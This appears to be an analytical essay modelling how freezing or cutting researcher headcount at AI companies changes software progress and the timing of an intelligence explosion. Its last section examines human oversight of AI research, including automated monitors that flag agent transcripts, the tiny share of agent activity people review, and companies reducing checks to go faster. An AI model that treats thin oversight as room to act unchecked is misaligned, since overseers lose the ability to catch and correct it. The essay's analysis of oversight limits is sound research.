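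The two definitions differ on how long the acceleration must last. Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether growth is accelerating at a given moment, and consider even a temporary spurt notable. Tadepalli requires the acceleration to continue as software improves without limit. A company with a fixed staff could meet the first definition for years and still fail the second, if the tasks that only people can do eventually limited overall progress.

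To observe such an acceleration directly, a company would have to stop adding both researchers and chips and then measure its software growth. No company has reported trying this. A hiring freeze alone would not be a clean test, because the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Before AI does the research

None of the papers discussed so far compares a company that stops hiring with one that keeps hiring, so the figures below are new calculations that put published values into the law of motion. The exponents are Forethought's medians: 0.5 for the weight on labour (α), 0.6 for stepping on toes (λ) and 0.25 for ideas getting harder to find (β). If hiring continues, headcount grows by 0.86 log points a year, which is Tadepalli's baseline. Compute grows by 1.19 log points a year, the growth rate of the chip stock. The calculations assume that people do all the research.

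With these inputs, the steady-growth formula gives software growth of 2.46 log points a year, a doubling about every 3.4 months. That is close to the three months that Forethought assumes for recent progress. If hiring stops and compute keeps growing, the steady rate drops to 1.43. The growth rate moves towards it along this path, where t is the number of years since the freeze:

growth of S = 1.43 / (1 − (1 − 1.43/2.46) · e^(−0.357t))

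One year after headcount is frozen, software is growing by 2.02 log points a year, and after two years by 1.80. If compute stops growing on the same day as headcount, the figures are 1.52 and 1.10, and growth fades towards zero.

Freezing headcount causes only a modest loss in the first year because the company keeps its existing researchers. A company that kept hiring would have 2.4 times as many by the end of the year. Labour has only half the weight in research input, and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so lacking them slows progress by 23%. The frozen company has also found fewer improvements, so more of the easy ones remain, which reduces the slowdown to 18%. Its software improves about 9-fold that year instead of 12-fold, a delay of five weeks.

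Cutting staff has a different time profile. The table shows software growth as a share of what it would have been with uninterrupted hiring.

| Action | At once | After one year | After two years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop hiring | 100% | 82% | 73% | 58% |
| Dismiss half the staff, then hire at the old rate | 81% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Dismiss half the staff, then stop hiring | 81% | 73% | 67% | 58% |
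| Stop hiring and stop adding chips | 100% | 62% | 45% | 0% |

Dismissing half the staff slows progress about as much on the first day as a freeze does after a year. If hiring then resumes at its old percentage rate, the growth rate recovers, but software stays about four months behind permanently. A one-year freeze followed by normal hiring eventually puts software five months behind, but only five weeks of that delay has occurred when the freeze ends. The rest accumulates afterwards because the company still has fewer people than it would have had without the freeze.

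In this version of the model, removing all the human researchers stops progress completely, however many chips the company owns. The equation is least reliable for changes this large, but this result is probably right because there is no AI to take over the research.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The percentages in the table do not depend on β, provided that software was growing at its steady rate when the freeze began, because a higher β lowers growth before and after the freeze in the same proportion. If software grew by only 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, the same inputs would imply a β of about 0.67, and a freeze would still slow growth by 18% after one year and 27% after two. The level of software does depend on β. After two years, the frozen company's software is 55% worse than it would have been without the freeze if β is 0.25, and 26% worse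 if β is 0.67. In both cases, it is about four months behind.

The growth rate of compute hardly affects the first year, but it largely determines software's eventual growth rate. In each row below, software initially grows at the steady rate for that row's compute growth.

| Yearly growth in compute | After one year | After two years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| 1.65-fold | 81% | 69% | 37% |
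| 2.6-fold | 82% | 72% | 53% |
| 3.3-fold | 82% | 73% | 58% |
| 4.5-fold | 83% | 75% | 64% |

The initial loss is so stable because it does not depend on compute. Just after the freeze, the annual growth rate falls by λ × α × headcount growth, or 26 percentage points with these values. Uncertainty about those three numbers therefore matters much more than uncertainty about compute. With λ at 0.3, the first-year slowdown is 11%, and with λ at 1, it is 24%. If labour's weight is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute, the slowdown is 12% after one year and 27% in the long run.

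The estimated effect of a freeze depends most on whose headcount is counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, far more slowly than staff at the leading laboratories. If the sector-wide rate is the relevant one, a freeze slows growth by only 5% in its first year and 15% in the long run, because there was less hiring to stop. A shortage of experiment compute would also shrink the effect, since researchers without chips add little.

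### While AI does part of the work

In Tadepalli's task model, a headcount freeze slows the growth of research labour less as AI takes over more tasks. When AI labour is worth 30 times the staff's, 1% more people adds 0.90% to research labour if AI can do half of the tasks and 0.19% if it can do 90%. If headcount would otherwise grow by 0.86 log points a year, a freeze would therefore lower the yearly growth of research labour by about 0.77 log points in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

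The share supplied by people shifts a little over a full year, so it is better to compare two companies at the end of the year that have the same software and AI labour, only one of which kept hiring. At Forethought's exponent of 0.3, the company that stopped hiring makes progress 23% more slowly with no AI, 20% more slowly when AI can do half of the tasks, and 4% more slowly when AI can do 90%. If AI labour then grows to 900 times the staff's while the automated share stays at 90%, the slowdown from a year's freeze rises to 15%, because people are scarce again.

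This comparison leaves out a delay that can compound, because a company that falls behind on software also automates its research later. Before automation, a software gap tends to close because the company behind has easier ideas left to find. When half of the tasks are automated, 1% more cumulative research raises current research input by about 2.9% at Tadepalli's central values, or by about 1.4% if labour has only half the weight, and the gap widens in either case. By the time AI can do 90% of the tasks, the figures are 1.2% and 0.6%, so the gap may be closing again.

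A freeze that begins earlier, while people still do all the research, mainly delays the start of the explosion. If AI can take over research once software reaches a certain level, the freeze delays that point by six weeks if it was due in one year, by 11 months if it was due in three years, and by more than two years if it was due in five. These delays are upper estimates for today's companies, because AI already does some of the work and growing training compute brings automation closer even if software lags.

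Chips also keep accumulating during the delay. In the three-year case, the company reaches the same software 11 months later with about three times as many chips. It can run three times as many AI researchers and give them three times as much compute for experiments, so progress at takeover is about twice as fast as it would have been without the freeze. A hiring freeze meant to gain time could lead to a later but more abrupt explosion if chips are not limited too. The effect is smaller if training compute helps to trigger the takeover, because the takeover then happens with less advanced software.

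### Once AI can do nearly everything

If human and AI labour add up, a headcount freeze after full automation has too small an effect to notice. When labour is 900 times what the staff alone supply, a company that stops hiring loses less than two hours of progress over the following year. If it dismissed all its staff on the day of full automation, it would lose about three hours.

Suppose instead that AI never learns 5% of research tasks, so people must always do them, and that AI labour is practically unlimited. Research input is then capped in proportion to headcount. A year without hiring leaves the pace of progress 23% lower than it would otherwise have been, the same loss as at a company with no AI. The company is far more productive than it was with only human researchers, but it depends just as much on the growth of its staff. Dismissing half the staff lowers the pace by 19%, as before,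 and dismissing everyone stops progress.

Tadepalli's central case lies between these: the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, and a freeze can slow an explosion but not prevent one. He suggests that governments that want to slow AI progress should target efficiency. At his baseline, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast AI learned new tasks. He does not explain how a regulator would measure or enforce such a cap, which looks far harder than counting employees.

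### What one more researcher is worth

As AI labour grows, an extra researcher adds less to the pace of progress if human and AI labour add together, and more if some tasks require people. The table shows this contribution as a multiple of what the researcher would add with no AI, with compute and the number of existing staff held fixed.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the staff's | Human and AI labour add up | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
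|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The last column makes hiring decisions hard to interpret. When AI supplies 30 times as much labour as the staff, an extra researcher is worth about half as much as before AI, so a company could sensibly stop hiring. If AI labour later grew to 900 times the staff's with no further tasks automated, the same researcher would be worth more than three times as much as before AI. An outsider who saw the freeze might conclude that people had become unnecessary just before they became the main constraint. Companies also stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a shortage of good candidates or a decision to spend the money on chips.

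Measuring software growth would not quickly settle the question either. If software had been improving by 0.92 log points a year, an 18% slowdown in the first year would cut annual growth from about 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold. Published estimates of yearly software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, so nobody outside the company could detect such a change. If growth did not slow at all, that would suggest AI labour had replaced the people the company would otherwise have hired, but it would not show whether AI could also replace the researchers who remained.

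In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose headcount as one of 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research. They treat a fall in headcount as a sign of more automation, and consider it fairly easy to estimate from public sources. Because no single measure tracks automation perfectly, they recommend using several together. They also suggest looking at how researchers' performance varies, judged for example by salary, since useful AI tools could widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest.

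The share of research spending that goes to staff would be more informative than their number, because it matches the weight on their labour if the budget is divided sensibly. With 30-fold AI labour and equal weights on labour and compute, staff would receive 45% of research spending if AI could do half of the tasks and about 10% if it could do 90%. If human and AI labour simply added up, staff would receive under 2%. Chan and colleagues propose a similar measure, compute's share of spending, but it combines the chips that run AI researchers with those that run experiments. A company short of experiment compute could therefore look highly automated by that measure.

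### When people have to approve the work

All these calculations treat people as a source of research labour. But people may also have to understand and approve what AI produces, in which case the pace of research depends on how long that takes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that this is the limit companies are now running into. People at the leading companies still set the general direction of research and make the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model.

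Their argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a research cycle has three human steps of one day each, and the AI's own work takes almost no time, automating one step makes the cycle 1.5 times as fast. Automating a second doubles its speed, and automating the last removes the limit. Because each automated step gives a larger speedup than the one before, Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into giving up all the human steps.

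Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the waiting delays the research, even infinitely fast AI would shorten a session by about 20%, while instant human replies would shorten it by about 80%. But a researcher may open many sessions and return to each when convenient. In that case the idle time shows that human attention is scarcer than AI labour, but not how much faster the research would go if people answered at once.

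Freezing headcount would slow approval only if work were queuing to be checked, because more reviewers would clear the queue sooner. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each human workday in November 2026. To check all of it, staff who did nothing else could spend at most 84 minutes on each agent workday. If agents' work doubled while headcount stayed fixed, they would have 42 minutes. Headcount is a continuing input in this case, unless the company accepts less careful checking or finds tools that make checking faster.

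If the delay comes from one executive taking a week to decide on a training run, hiring reviewers does not shorten it. Someone must make the decision, but the number of researchers does not affect how long it takes.

Companies can avoid both limits by checking less. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that people look at about 0.0001% of AI agents' activity or less. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, other AI systems filter them, and staff read about 50. These checks look for harmful behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how carefully engineers review code or experimental results. But they show that a company can greatly increase the volume of AI work without hiring enough people to look at it.

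Human oversight can limit the pace of research without being adequate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approval without understanding is meaningless, and that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. It cites a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If reviewers had to understand what they approved, such a rule would tie the pace of research to the number of competent reviewers, even if AI could do every task.

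Automation could help supply those reviewers. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments have more time for oversight, although companies may use that time to advance capabilities instead. People who stop doing hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A freeze at least keeps experienced staff, whereas a cut removes reviewers just as AI systems are producing more work to check. It is unknown how much a freeze or a cut would slow research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports no direct evidence on the extent to which time-intensive steps of any kind would slow progress.
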